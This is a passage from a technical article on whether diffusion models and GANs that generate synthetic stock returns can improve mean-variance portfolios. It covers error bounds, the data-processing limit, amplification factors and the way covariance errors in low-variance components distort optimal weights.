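Λ_s is a diagonal matrix containing each asset's combined variance from its own news and the added noise. F̂ is the average value of the factors given the noisy returns, and it depends on those returns only through k weighted sums. For 500 stocks and five factors, the nonlinear part therefore has five sums and the noise time as inputs, and five outputs. Chen and colleagues regroup the terms into a factor part, which depends only on the k sums, and a linear remainder. The factor part recovers the distribution of the factors, and the remainder gives each stock the right amount of variance from its own news.

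The network has the same form. It scales the noisy returns, combines them into k numbers, passes these through a small neural network and maps the result back to all the assets, with a direct linear connection from input to output. For 500 stocks and five factors, training has to find 2,500 sensitivities and 500 variances, as well as the weights of the small network. An ordinary factor covariance matrix of that size needs 3,015 numbers, so the two models are closely related. Under the model's assumptions, the true covariance matrix is exactly an ordinary factor covariance matrix. The small network adds detail about the shape of the factors' distribution, such as whether large losses are more common than large gains, but the mean-variance objective ignores this detail.

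The model also restricts expected returns. It assumes that the assets' own news averages zero, so μ = βE[F] and 500 unknown means reduce to five. In the earlier example with 500 stocks and five years of data, the loss from errors in the means was about 1,670 percentage points a year. If that investor knew the sensitivities and estimated only the five factor means, the loss would be k/(2γY), or about 17 points. That is still a large loss, and the reduction is real only if stocks earn no average return beyond what their factor sensitivities explain. The reduction comes from this assumption, so an investor could get it without generating any data.

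Stopping at s₀ has a familiar effect as well. With a perfect score, the synthetic returns have the covariance matrix

(1 − h)Σ + hI,

where h is the variance of the noise that remains. This is linear shrinkage of Σ towards the identity matrix, in the form that Ledoit and Wolf use, and the means shrink towards zero at the same time. A model that stops at s₀ = 0.1 shrinks the covariance matrix by about 10%. Users who stop much closer to zero get almost no shrinkage from this source.

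### What the error bounds guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove upper limits on the model's error, assuming that the returns are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the factors have thin tails, and the score changes smoothly. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic terms. The last column shows how much more data would halve each limit with five factors.

| Quantity | Growth with assets | Decline with data | Data needed to halve it |
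|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the score | N^(5/2) | T^(−2/(k+5)) | 32 times |
| Distance between true and generated distributions | N^(5/4) | T^(−1/(2(k+5))) | about 1 million times |
| Error of the covariance matrix | N^(5/4) | T^(−1/(k+5)) | 1,024 times |

The middle row uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The covariance error is expressed as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. An investor can generate enough vectors to make the sampling noise in step 5 negligible, but these limits depend on the T real observations and do not fall as m increases.

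The result is useful mainly because the exponent of T depends on the number of factors, not the number of assets. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Subspace Multi-Modal Modeling for Diffusion Models*, note that standard bounds on the error shrink only as T^(−1/N). For 500 assets, halving such a bound would take 2^500 times as much data. A rate of T^(−1/10) is much faster but still slow, since halving the bound would take about 1,000 times as much data.

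The ordinary sample covariance matrix is a more relevant comparison for a portfolio investor. With thin-tailed returns and more periods than assets, its error is of order √(N/T), again as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. For 500 stocks, 1,250 days and five factors, that is about 0.6, while the corresponding expression for the diffusion model is about 1,160. The missing constants make this comparison rough, but the diffusion model's error bound also falls more slowly as data accumulate, and the logarithmic terms weaken it further. With just one of those terms included, the part of the bound that should shrink with T stays above 1 until there are about 20 billion observations. The theorem shows that the method would find the right covariance matrix with enough data, but it gives no reason to expect a better estimate than the sample covariance matrix from a realistic history.

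The limit is loose partly because its proof relies on estimating the score, which describes the whole distribution of returns, while a covariance matrix requires much less. Stronger assumptions about the factors also give faster rates. Yang and colleagues report that earlier work reached 1/√T by assuming normally distributed hidden variables. *Optimal Statistical Guarantees for Diffusion Models on Low-Dimensional, Multi-Modal Data* proves that the number of observations needed for an error of size e is at most about (1/e)^k when k is at least 2. With k = 5, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32. That result measures error in the distribution differently, so it does not directly give a limit for the covariance matrix.

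Chen and colleagues expect their model to do better in practice than their theory predicts, because real distributions are often smoother than the assumptions require. Their simulations support this. With 2,048 assets and 16 factors, raising the number of observations, T, from 512 to 8,192 lowered the average error in the 16 leading eigenvalues from 14.4% to 6.9%. The theoretical rate, T^(−1/21), implies a fall of only about an eighth. The evidence for the diffusion factor model therefore has to come from experiments.

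### Generating tomorrow's returns from today's characteristics

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Factor-Based Conditional Diffusion Model for Contextual Portfolio Optimization*, start from a different equation:

R_{t+1} = f(X_t) + u_{t+1}.

X_t is a table of characteristics that investors can observe on day t, f is an unknown function and u is a random shock with an unknown but unchanging distribution. The paper calls the characteristics factors, but they describe individual companies, unlike the hidden common factors in the model of Chen and colleagues. The data cover 118 large Chinese stocks, with 208 characteristics for each, all based on prices and trading volumes, such as the average price over the past 20 days.

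The network is again trained to estimate the noise added to real returns, but it also receives each stock's characteristics from the previous day. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it processes each stock roughly as a language model processes a word. The network rescales and shifts the numbers that represent a stock based on that stock's own characteristics. A mechanism called attention then combines information across stocks, which allows the generated returns to be correlated.

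The network uses the same weights for every stock, so seven years of data provide about 200,000 pairs of characteristics and returns to train on, compared with 1,700 if each stock had its own network. Pairs from the same day share the same market news, so they contain less information than 200,000 independent pairs would. They are much more useful for learning how stocks will perform relative to each other than for learning the return of the whole market.

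Bagchi, Tesfaye and Shastri (2026), in *Factor Dimensionality and the Bias–Variance Tradeoff in Diffusion Portfolio Models*, found that a similar model underfitted with too few characteristics and overfitted with too many. An investor therefore also has to choose how many characteristics to use, and that choice can itself be overfitted to past data.

On each trading day, Gao and colleagues feed the latest characteristics into the model, generate 500, 1,000 or 2,000 return vectors for the next day, and compute their mean and covariance matrix. The optimiser then chooses a fully invested portfolio without short positions. Their preferred version also subtracts trading costs from the objective. They solve a second problem that replaces variance with conditional value at risk, here the average loss on the worst 5% of days. This measure depends on the shape of the distribution, and the optimiser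 can use the generated returns directly as scenarios, so the second problem makes fuller use of a generator than the mean-variance objective.

Using so few draws brings back some of the estimation error that the generator was meant to reduce. For a stock with 2% daily volatility, the average of 500 draws has a standard error of 0.09 percentage points a day, or about 22 points a year. With 2,000 draws, it is still about 11 points a year. This noise comes only from the simulation, and more computing time could make it negligible. Gao and colleagues found that portfolios based on fewer draws changed more from day to day and had higher trading costs.

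### From a wrong distribution to a worse portfolio

Gao and colleagues prove that a generated distribution close to the true one leads to a nearly optimal portfolio. They measure closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂. Imagine pairing every possible true return vector with a generated one so that the vectors in each pair are as close together as possible overall. W₂ is the root-mean-square distance between the paired vectors. The theorem states that, on average over market conditions,

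loss in the mean-variance objective ≤ 2(1 + 2γ√M) × W₂,

where M is an upper limit on the average squared length of a return vector.

The proof starts from the distance between the two distributions, W₂. No asset's mean can differ by more than W₂, and no variance or covariance by more than 4√M × W₂. For a fully invested portfolio without short positions, these differences change the objective by at most (1 + 2γ√M) × W₂. An investor who uses the generated distribution may underrate the truly best portfolio and overrate the chosen one, each by up to this amount, so the loss is at most twice as large, which explains the factor of 2. The theorem therefore limits the loss from the optimiser's tendency to select overestimated assets.

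This argument depends on the limits on positions. If long and short positions together came to ten times the investor's wealth, an error in the means could do ten times as much harm and an error in the covariances a hundred times as much. The theorem therefore does not limit the harm that such errors can do to the unconstrained plug-in investor in the earlier examples.

Even with the constraints, the limit is far too loose to use as a forecast. For 118 stocks with 2% daily volatility and the γ of 100 that Gao and colleagues use for daily returns, the multiplier is about 89. If the generator's only error is that each stock's mean is off by 0.05 percentage points a day, W₂ is 0.54% and the theorem's limit on the loss is 48% a day. The actual loss cannot exceed 0.1% a day, because the error changes the estimated return of any permitted portfolio by at most 0.05 percentage points.

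A further theorem limits W₂ itself. Its upper bound is proportional to the twelfth root of a sum of three errors:

- the error from starting with pure noise instead of fully noised returns;
- the error from removing the noise in a finite number of steps;
- the network's expected squared error in estimating the noise, divided by a number that is about 0.0001 for a common noise schedule.

Because of the twelfth root, halving the limit requires the sum to fall by a factor of 4,096. Gao and colleagues conclude that the portfolios converge towards the optimum as the training loss falls. But the network's expected error cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect network cannot determine exactly how much of a noisy return is noise, as the 0.82 example showed. The limit therefore stays above zero even when the generated distribution is exactly right. A sharper theorem would count only the part of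 the error that a better network could avoid.

The number of real observations does not appear in this limit. The theorem takes the network's expected error on the true distribution as given, and that error includes all the estimation error from a short history. A network that has memorised seven years of returns can have a very low loss on those years but a high expected error on new ones. Chen and colleagues connect the error to the sample size, but only for a fixed distribution with a factor structure. An investor cannot use either theorem to work out how accurate a generator will be after training on a few years of returns from a changing market.

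## Does synthetic data add information? The argument premise by premise

A short argument suggests that synthetic returns can never improve a portfolio:

1. A generative model's output depends only on the observed returns and on random numbers.
2. So an investor who already has the observed returns learns nothing more about the true means and covariances from the synthetic ones.
3. So no method that uses synthetic returns can beat the best method that uses only the observed ones.
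4. So a portfolio built from synthetic returns can be no better than the plug-in portfolio.

If a generator uses only the investor's own return history, statements 2 and 3 are correct. Statement 4 still does not follow, because the plug-in portfolio is far from the best use of that history. Many generators use more than that history, which makes statement 1 false.

### A million synthetic years

The claim that synthetic returns carry no new information is a case of the data-processing inequality. This theorem holds that no processing of data can increase the information it contains about an unknown quantity. Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2021), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, applied it to particle physics, where researchers train GANs on slow simulations of particle collisions to get more simulated collisions cheaply. For returns, the joint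 probability of a history, the generator trained on it and the synthetic returns is

P(history | μ, Σ) × P(generator | history) × P(synthetic returns | generator).

Only P(history | μ, Σ) depends on the true parameters. When an investor compares two candidate values of μ by dividing one joint probability by the other, everything else cancels, so the ratio is the same as it would be without the synthetic data.

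Suppose a stock with 20% volatility has earned an average of 5% a year more than bills over 30 years. If returns are normal, true means of 4% and 6% fit this record equally well. A generator trained on the record might produce a million years of returns that also average 5%. An investor who treated them as real data would estimate the mean at 5%, give or take a few hundredths of a point, and would reject both 4% and 6%, even though both are still as plausible as they were before.

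*The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal correction for this mistake, which multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 + m/n), where n is the number of real observations used for training and m is the number of synthetic ones generated. With 30 real years and 3,000 synthetic ones, the correction raises the standard error of the mean from 0.37 points to 3.67, slightly worse than the 3.65 from the real data alone. In the paper's simulations of medical data, treating synthetic data as real produced far too many false findings. The correction was not enough for neural generators, because their bias and variability shrink more slowly as the training sample grows.

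### The best method and the plug-in portfolio

Matchev and colleagues prove that using synthetic data cannot beat the best method of analysing the original data. Training a generator and analysing its output requires only the original data, so it is itself one method of analysing that data and cannot beat the best one.

As with the older remedies, "best" has to mean best on average over a range of plausible markets.

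The random numbers only do harm. Suppose an investor knows the covariance matrix, fits a normal distribution to T periods of returns and estimates the means from m synthetic periods. The synthetic average contains the original sampling error plus fresh simulation error, so

expected loss = N/(2γT) + N/(2γm).

If the investor generates as many periods as the original history contains, the expected loss is twice that of the plug-in portfolio. With unlimited synthetic returns, the expected loss falls to that of the plug-in portfolio.

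An investor can do better than that with the same data by using James-Stein shrinkage, as the example with ten uncorrelated stocks showed. Unlimited synthetic returns from a generator built around the James-Stein estimates would lead to exactly this portfolio. This refutes statement 4, although the generator contains no new information about the market.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026), a computational chemistry study, shows that any unbiased estimate built from real data and any number of synthetic observations has a variance no smaller than the Cramér-Rao bound, a limit set by the real data alone. When returns are normally distributed and their means are unrestricted, the sample average already reaches this limit. A generator can therefore improve on the sample average only by introducing bias, as shrinkage does.

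### What the designer adds

People who build a generator decide how many factors it has, what kind of network it uses and when training stops. Some of these choices reflect market beliefs that did not come from the investor's return history. The data-processing inequality does not limit how much a correct belief can help.

Usually, though, the investor could use the same belief without generating any data, as with the diffusion factor model's restriction on expected returns. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) give the example of finding the lowest point of a parabola from ten data points. Fitting a parabola to the points works much better than picking the lowest one. But fitting it to the output of a generator trained on those points should work no better than fitting it to the points themselves. Matchev and colleagues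 call this "interpolating from an interpolation".

The belief must also be about the quantity the investor needs. Neural networks tend to learn smooth distributions, and smoothness is a reasonable assumption about returns. A simple smooth generator adds independent noise with mean zero and variance h to each return in a bootstrap draw. Its output distribution has the same mean as the sample and covariance matrix Σ̂ + hI. Smoothing therefore fills the gaps between past returns without changing the estimated means. Its effect on the covariance matrix resembles linear shrinkage, which the investor can compute directly in one line of arithmetic.

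### Pretraining on other series

A pretrained model learns from a large collection of other series, so its output depends on real data that are not in the investor's history. Huang et al. and Matchev et al. both name training on outside data as a way around the information limit.

Time-series foundation models, such as TimeGPT, TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos, are pretrained forecasting models. Those that output a whole distribution can also generate next-period returns. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) benchmarks six foundation models, without training them on the series to be forecast, alongside five models trained separately on each stock. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) cautions that a model trained on mostly non-financial series may learn about seasons, trends and long memory, but that these patterns need not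 help to rank stocks by return. That study also evaluates models trained further on financial data and models trained from scratch on financial series alone.

Other stocks' returns are clearly more relevant than electricity demand or web traffic. Suppose the true expected returns of many stocks are spread around a common average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and pretraining reveals both the average and the spread. An investor could combine this with 30 years of returns on one stock and reduce the standard error of its mean from 3.65 points to 1.75. Reaching 1.75 points with that stock's returns alone would take 130 years of data.

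The common average is hard to learn because stocks respond to the same market news, so adding more of them from the same years helps less and less. With 20% volatility and correlations of 0.3, the average return of thousands of stocks still has a volatility of 11% a year, and its mean over 30 years has a standard error of 2 percentage points. To reduce that error, the investor needs returns from other decades or from markets that move differently, and has to assume that those markets had similar expected returns. Pretraining is more promising for learning differences between stocks, since most of the effect of shared news cancels out when their returns are compared.

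Pretraining also makes it easy to contaminate the test by accident. If the pretraining collection includes series that run into the test period, the model may have learned from the events it is supposed to forecast, and the test is no longer out of sample.

### Drawing more from a fixed generator

A generator that has finished training has its own value for a statistic such as a mean or a variance. Call this value θ + a, where θ is the true value and a is the generator's bias. Cetingoz and Lehalle prove that if the size of a exceeds a tolerance b, the chance that an estimate lands within b of θ goes to zero as an investor draws more returns from the generator. This is because the estimate converges on θ + a.

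Suppose a stock's true expected excess return is 6%, but the generator's is 8%. Volatility is 20%, and the investor wants to be within one point of the truth:

| Synthetic years | Standard error | Chance of landing within one point | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.65 points | 19% | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 2.00 points | 24% | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.63 points | 6% | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.20 points | less than one in a million | 2.0 points |

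As draws are added, the chance of landing within one point rises at first, while simulation noise sometimes offsets the bias, and then falls towards zero. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) falls with each row of the table. For an investor who knows the covariance matrix, the portfolio loss depends on the squared error in the means, so extra draws always lower the expected loss.

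Cetingoz and Lehalle mention a rule of thumb from bootstrap practice of generating roughly as many observations as the original sample contains. This is sensible if the spread of the synthetic results is meant to show how uncertain the estimate is, but it adds avoidable noise if the only goal is good portfolio weights.

The result does not show whether the generator's bias is larger than the error in the sample. The average of 30 real years is within one point of the true value 22% of the time and has a typical error of 3.65 points. With enough draws, the generator in the table is never within one point, but its typical error is much smaller. A generator with a bias of half a point would, with enough draws, be within one point almost every time. If the generator is a normal distribution fitted to the sample, its bias equals the sampling error, so unlimited draws reproduce the sample's 22%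 success rate.

Cetingoz and Lehalle assume that a generator's error shrinks as its training sample grows, which they describe as placing the synthetic value between the true value and the sample value. Taken literally, that description would make the generator at least as accurate as the sample every time, which is more than a sceptic would grant. Their real objection is that nobody should expect a generator to be biased in a helpful direction without good reason to think it resembles the way economic forces produce returns. A known factor structure might be such a reason, but an architecture's popularity in image generation is not.

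### The amplification factor

Physicists measure what a generator is worth with an amplification factor. Take a generator trained on T real observations, and let T_equiv be the number of real observations that would estimate a given quantity as accurately as unlimited synthetic ones. The amplification factor is

G = T_equiv / T.

A factor above 1 means the generator beats its own training data for that quantity when the analyst uses both in the same way.

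Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, work out a simple case in which the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator is a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation and a mean estimated from T observations. The quantity to estimate is the probability of a value between 0 and 0.5, which is 0.191 under the true distribution.

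Without a generator, the probability can be estimated by the share of real observations that fall in the interval. The variance of that share is 0.191 × 0.809/T, or about 0.155/T. The generator's probability is wrong only because its mean is wrong. A small error in the mean changes the probability by about 0.047 times that error, where 0.047 is the height of the normal curve at 0 minus its height at 0.5. The variance of the sample mean is 1/T, so the generator's probability has a variance of about 0.047²/T, or 0.0022/T. Dividing 0.155 by 0.0022 gives an amplification factor of about 70. A generator trained on 1,000 observations would therefore estimate this probability about as accurately as counting 70,000 real ones.

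The factor is so large because the interval lies near the peak of the curve. When the estimated mean is slightly off, the generator gains nearly as much probability at one end of the interval as it loses at the other. The same calculation gives very different factors for other quantities:

| Quantity | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| Probability of a value between 0 and 0.5 | 70 |
| Probability of a value below −2 | 7.6 |
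| Probability of a value above 0 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 1 |

The factor for the mean is exactly 1. The average of unlimited synthetic observations is the generator's mean, which is the sample mean of the T training observations. Its variance is 1/T, so it takes T real observations to estimate the mean with the same precision.

Fitting a normal distribution with an unrestricted covariance matrix gains nothing either, because unlimited draws from the fitted distribution reproduce the sample covariance matrix. The factor is therefore 1 for every variance and covariance and for anything calculated from them, including the minimum-variance portfolio. A generator can have a factor of 70 for a probability and still give the investor the plug-in portfolio.

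The factor of 70 comes from knowing that the distribution is normal. If it is not, the generator can help very little. Suppose the true returns follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the heavy tails described earlier (a tail index of 3), scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The true probability of a value between 0 and 0.5 is then 27.5%, but the normal generator still gives about 19%. An estimate from unlimited synthetic data would be no more accurate than one from counting 29 real observations. If the investor had trained the generator on 1,000 real observations, the amplification factor would be 0.03.

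### An assumption that does help the means

A restriction on the means can raise their factor above 1. In the earlier example of ten uncorrelated stocks, each has 20% volatility, and five have a true expected excess return of 4% and five have 8%. If a generator assumes that all ten have the same mean and estimates it from 30 years of returns, pooling cuts the sampling variance of each estimated mean by a factor of ten, but every estimate is about 2 percentage points off because the assumption is false.

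The expected squared error is 400/300 + 4, or 5.3 squared percentage points, compared with 400/30, or 13.3, for the separate sample means. Reaching 5.3 with those means would take 75 years of data, so the amplification factor is 2.5. The portfolio's expected loss falls in the same proportion, from 5.56 points a year to 2.22.

The same generator and the separate means are equally accurate with 90 years of data. With more data, the generator does worse, because its 2-point bias stays while the sampling error in the separate means keeps shrinking. With 300 years of real returns, the generator is only as accurate as separate means estimated from 97 years, an amplification factor of about 0.3. The factor therefore depends on the quantity being estimated, the sample size and the market. To calculate it, an investor would need to know how widely the true means are spread, which is part of what the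 investor is trying to estimate.

### Gains in physics and chemistry

In *GANplifying Event Samples*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement of amplification by a neural generator. They trained a GAN on 100 points from a distribution with two peaks, divided the range into cells of equal probability and calculated how far the share of points in each cell was from the true share. By this measure, 10,000 generated points were as accurate as 150 to 500 real ones, depending on the number of cells. A direct fit of two normal curves to the same 100 points was as accurate as 300 to 1,000 real points. The GAN had learned some, but not all, of the structure assumed in the direct fit.

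With five variables and 500 training points, the amplification factor was nearly 4 when the space was divided into 243 cells and about 25 with 7,776 cells. Most of the 7,776 cells contained no training points, so counting real points was a very poor way to estimate their probabilities, and the factor rose without any improvement in the GAN. A large amplification factor can therefore reflect a weak method of using the real data as much as a good generator.

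Matchev and colleagues illustrate this criticism with a deliberately silly example. Suppose an analysis throws away half of its data at random. A GAN trained on the full dataset could supply the analysis with unlimited points, which would make up for the waste and give an amplification factor of 2. Researchers could then report smaller error bars because they know the factor in advance. In a realistic case they don't know it, and an improvement of unknown size cannot reduce the uncertainty they report. Butter and colleagues could calculate their factors only because they knew the true distribution. Researchers could instead compare the generator with a very large new set of real simulations, but then they would no longer need the generator.

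Bahl and colleagues offer a partial answer. They train a network that also estimates the uncertainty in its own parameters, and they use the resulting variation in its output to estimate the generator's error without knowing the true distribution. On a ring-shaped test distribution in two dimensions, the estimated factor was about 7 and agreed reasonably well with the true one. In four dimensions, the estimate was 2.8, but the true factor was 1.3. They warn that the estimate may be too optimistic when the training set is small, which is when an investor would most want to use it.

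In *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, Watts and Crow (2024) use the entropy of a histogram and find that N observations of one variable can support at most about N^1.5 generated ones before the histogram stops representing the distribution well. For 1,250 days of returns, the limit is about 44,000 generated observations. The extra observations make the histogram less noisy but don't reveal finer detail than the original data could show.

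The October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues is the closest to finance in form, because it generates time series. They simulated a molecule in a liquid and recorded the randomly fluctuating energy gap between two of its electronic states. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of this series, or 100,000 steps, cut into overlapping windows of 1,024 steps. They used the generated series to estimate how strongly the fluctuations at one moment correlate with those a little later, and how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. They compared these estimates with nearly exact values from a reference simulation 100 times as long as the training data.

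The synthetic series gave estimates as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation, an amplification factor of 2.5 to 5. The error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data. Huang and colleagues explain this limit by splitting the expected squared error into bias, simulation noise, and the variation between generators trained on different samples or from different random starting points. Generating more synthetic data removes only the simulation noise.

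This is good evidence that a neural generator can beat the raw estimates from its own training data, but it has two limitations for a portfolio investor. The range from 2.5 to 5 comes from four models trained on the same stretch of simulation with different random starting points, so it does not show how much the gain would vary between training samples. Huang and colleagues also rescaled the series to mean zero and variance one before training, and the quantities they studied describe fluctuations around the mean. The experiment therefore suggests that a generator can reduce noise in an estimate of something like a covariance, but it does not test whether one can improve an estimated mean.

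### Why market returns are a harder case

Huang and colleagues could check their generator by running the simulation for longer. Markets have only one history, and new data arrives slowly. Ten more years of returns on a stock with 20% volatility would be far too few to distinguish a generator whose mean is off by 2 points from a sample average that is off by 4. Testing many stocks together helps, but less than one would expect from the number of stocks.

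The definition of the amplification factor also assumes that more real observations could be drawn from the same distribution, which is not possible in a changing market. A factor of 3 for a generator trained on 30 years of returns would mean that the generator was as useful as 90 years of returns from an unchanging market, which nobody has ever observed.

Diefenbacher and colleagues conclude that amplification is reasonable when the smoothness assumptions hold and the training data contain every important feature of the true distribution. They consider it suitable for well-understood computer simulations but warn against simply amplifying experimental measurements, which may have features nobody has seen yet. Market returns are measurements too. If a history contains no banking crisis, a generator trained only on that history provides no basis for estimating how often one should occur or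 which stocks would fall together.

Investors also need different estimates from the ones that generators have improved most in physics. Fitting a smooth curve to noisy data is a good way to estimate the probability that a value falls within a range. But a portfolio optimiser needs expected returns, for which smoothing has an amplification factor of 1. It also needs accurate variances for the least volatile combinations of assets, which Cetingoz and Lehalle argue standard training tends to neglect.

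## Why a realistic generator can still give bad portfolios

A generator can closely reproduce volatilities, correlations and extreme returns and still lead to a poor portfolio. Standard training mostly corrects errors in combinations of assets whose returns vary a lot, but the optimiser is most sensitive to errors in combinations whose returns vary little.

### Equal errors with unequal costs

In principal components, the optimal holding of component k is yₖ/(γλₖ), where yₖ is its expected excess return and λₖ its variance. This holding adds yₖ²/(2γλₖ), the component's squared Sharpe ratio divided by 2γ, to the certainty equivalent. Two components with the same Sharpe ratio therefore add the same amount, whatever their variances. But the investor needs a larger position in the one with lower variance, so the same absolute error in estimating its variance reduces the certainty equivalent more.

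If a generator gives the component a variance of λ̃ₖ instead of λₖ, the investor loses a fraction (λₖ/λ̃ₖ − 1)² of what the component could have added. Cetingoz and Lehalle point out that generators typically learn by reducing a distance, such as the Wasserstein distance W₂, between real and generated returns in ordinary units. For normal distributions with the same means and components, squared W₂ is the sum of the squared errors in the components' volatilities. A two-point error in volatility therefore adds the same amount to squared W₂ whichever component it is in. The table shows the effect of such errors in the sum and the difference of stocks A and B.

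| Component | True volatility | Generated volatility | Holding, relative to the correct one | Loss, as a share of the component's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 27.9% | 25.9% | 1.16 | 3% |
| Sum | 27.9% | 29.9% | 0.87 | 2% |
| Difference | 4.5% | 2.5% | 3.27 | 516% |
| Difference | 4.5% | 6.5% | 0.48 | 27% |

All four errors add the same amount to squared W₂, but understating the volatility of the difference does by far the most harm. An investor who made that error would do better to avoid the component altogether.

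This mismatch does not affect every training objective. With an ideal discriminator, the original GAN objective measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which does not change when the components are rescaled. Maximum likelihood also penalises relative rather than absolute errors in variance. In theory, neither objective favours the large components, but in practice a network with limited size and training time may still learn them better.

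### What a limited generator leaves out

Feizi, Farnia and colleagues (2017) prove the most extreme form of the problem in *Understanding GANs*. They assume that the data are normally distributed with mean zero and that no combination of the variables is constant. A linear generator turns r independent normal random numbers into N variables, with r no larger than N. Training minimises squared W₂ against the true distribution, so there is no sampling error. The best generator then reproduces the r largest principal components exactly and gives the others zero variance.

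If the generator used a single random number for A and B, it would reproduce only movements in the sum of their returns. Each stock would have a volatility of 19.7% instead of 20%, and the generated returns would contain 97.5% of the true total variance. The correlation would be 1 instead of 0.95. Charts of either stock would look right, but the difference between their returns would appear riskless. If their estimated expected returns differed at all, an optimiser that allowed short sales would take an unlimited position in that difference.

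The best generator with as many random inputs as assets reproduces the whole covariance matrix. The theorem is therefore about generators with fewer random inputs than assets, and it does not prove that a flexible neural network will ignore small components. Cetingoz and Lehalle read it more broadly, as a sign that generic training gives small components less priority.

Feizi and colleagues found that unstable training can also make GANs get covariances wrong. They trained two types of Wasserstein GAN on 100,000 observations of 32 independent normal variables with equal variances, so neglect of small components could not explain the errors. Some runs oscillated and others settled on poor solutions, and in most cases the covariance error was still well above zero after 20,000 passes through the data. A GAN they designed for normal data, with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator,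 trained in under a second. With enough random inputs, its best solution is the sample covariance matrix, so an investor who used its returns would end up with the plug-in portfolio.

Diffusion models can learn small components too, but more slowly. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) solves the training process exactly for linear networks and finds that the time needed to learn a component's variance is roughly inversely proportional to that variance. The difference between A and B would take about 39 times as long to learn as their sum. In experiments, deep fully connected networks showed the same pattern, but convolutional networks learned many components almost at once. *First Learn, Then Memorize*, a 2026 paper on the same bias, cites related work in which a two-layer network also learns the features of a distribution one after another.

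If an investor stops training early to keep the network from memorising past returns, the network may have learned the market as a whole but not the differences between similar stocks. In Wang and Pehlevan's linear model, every component's generated variance starts at the same value and moves towards its true value. If a small component's variance is still too high when training stops, the investor bets too little on it, much as with shrinkage. If it is still too low, the investor bets too much, and the loss can be many times larger.

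### The cost of a small rotation

A generator can also get the make-up of a component wrong. Cetingoz and Lehalle consider a covariance matrix with the correct eigenvalues in which component k is rotated by a small angle ε towards the first component, usually the market. The first component turns by the same angle so that the two stay perpendicular. The squared change in Σ⁻¹μ, which determines the weights, is

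(1/λ₁ − 1/λₖ)² × sin²ε × (y₁² + yₖ²).

Suppose the first three eigenvalues are 150, 20 and 2. The first factor is (1/150 − 1/20)² = 0.0019 for the second component and (1/150 − 1/2)² = 0.243 for the third. If both components have the same expected return, the same rotation does about 130 times as much damage in the third as in the second.

The damage comes from hidden exposure to the market. After a rotation of five degrees, a portfolio that appears to have a variance of 2 has a true variance of 3.1, because it contains a little of the first component. For the second component, the same rotation raises the variance only from 20 to 21.

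The figure of 130 measures the distance between two sets of weights. For small rotations, the investor's loss in certainty equivalent is about 116 times larger in the third component. Both figures assume equal expected returns, which would give the third component a Sharpe ratio more than three times that of the second. With equal Sharpe ratios, the loss is about 13 times larger.

Equal rotations are also an assumption. In a sample covariance matrix of normally distributed returns, sampling error typically rotates the second component towards the first 3.6 times as far as it rotates the third. This exactly offsets the 13-fold difference in sensitivity, so with equal Sharpe ratios the two expected losses are the same. The sample matrix is therefore most accurate where the optimiser is most sensitive. Training a generator on distances in ordinary units does not ensure this, and the generator's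 errors in small components can be much larger than the sampling error in the data.

### A GAN trained on S&P 500 stocks

To see whether this happens in practice, Cetingoz and Lehalle trained a simple GAN on the returns of S&P 500 stocks and checked its output throughout training. They compared the covariance matrix of the generated returns with that of the training data. They also built portfolios from the generated returns and from the real data, and compared the portfolios' returns.

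The covariance matrix improved quickly during the first half of training, but the minimum-variance portfolios remained unlike those from the real data. They improved slowly, and only in the second half. Portfolios built by hierarchical risk parity were less affected. That method groups similar assets into a tree and divides money between branches according to their risk, without inverting the covariance matrix.

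The experiment shows that a good average fit to the covariance matrix can hide errors that matter to an optimiser. For example, if the generated covariance of A and B were 0.036 instead of 0.038, the error would be only 5%, but the variance of their difference would double. The experiment does not show that the GAN's portfolios would have done worse on new data. The benchmark was the in-sample minimum-variance portfolio, which contains estimation error, and a generator that matched it perfectly would have reproduced that error. The network was also very simple, so a better one might have learned the small components sooner.

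### Errors that do not matter to the minimum-variance portfolio

Some covariance errors leave the minimum-variance portfolio unchanged even though they would badly distort a mean-variance portfolio. Write E for the error in the covariance matrix and w for the true minimum-variance weights. Fonseca shows that, for small errors, the change in the weights is approximately

−(I − w**1**′) Σ⁻¹Ew.

As before, errors in the assets' covariances with the portfolio (the entries of Ew) cancel if they are the same for every asset. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then magnifies any remaining error in the low-variance components.

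The true minimum-variance portfolio of A and B holds half of each. If a generator produces a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the weights do not change, because both stocks' covariances with the portfolio fall by the same amount. But the same error would lead a mean-variance investor who expects A to earn more than B to halve the bet on that difference. If the generator instead raises A's variance from 0.040 to 0.042, the minimum-variance weights move to one-third A and two-thirds B. Even then, true volatility rises only from 19.75% to 19.78%, because the two stocks are close substitutes. Fonseca therefore recommends judging covariance estimates by the variance of the resulting portfolios instead of by the error in the matrix, a test that also suits generators.

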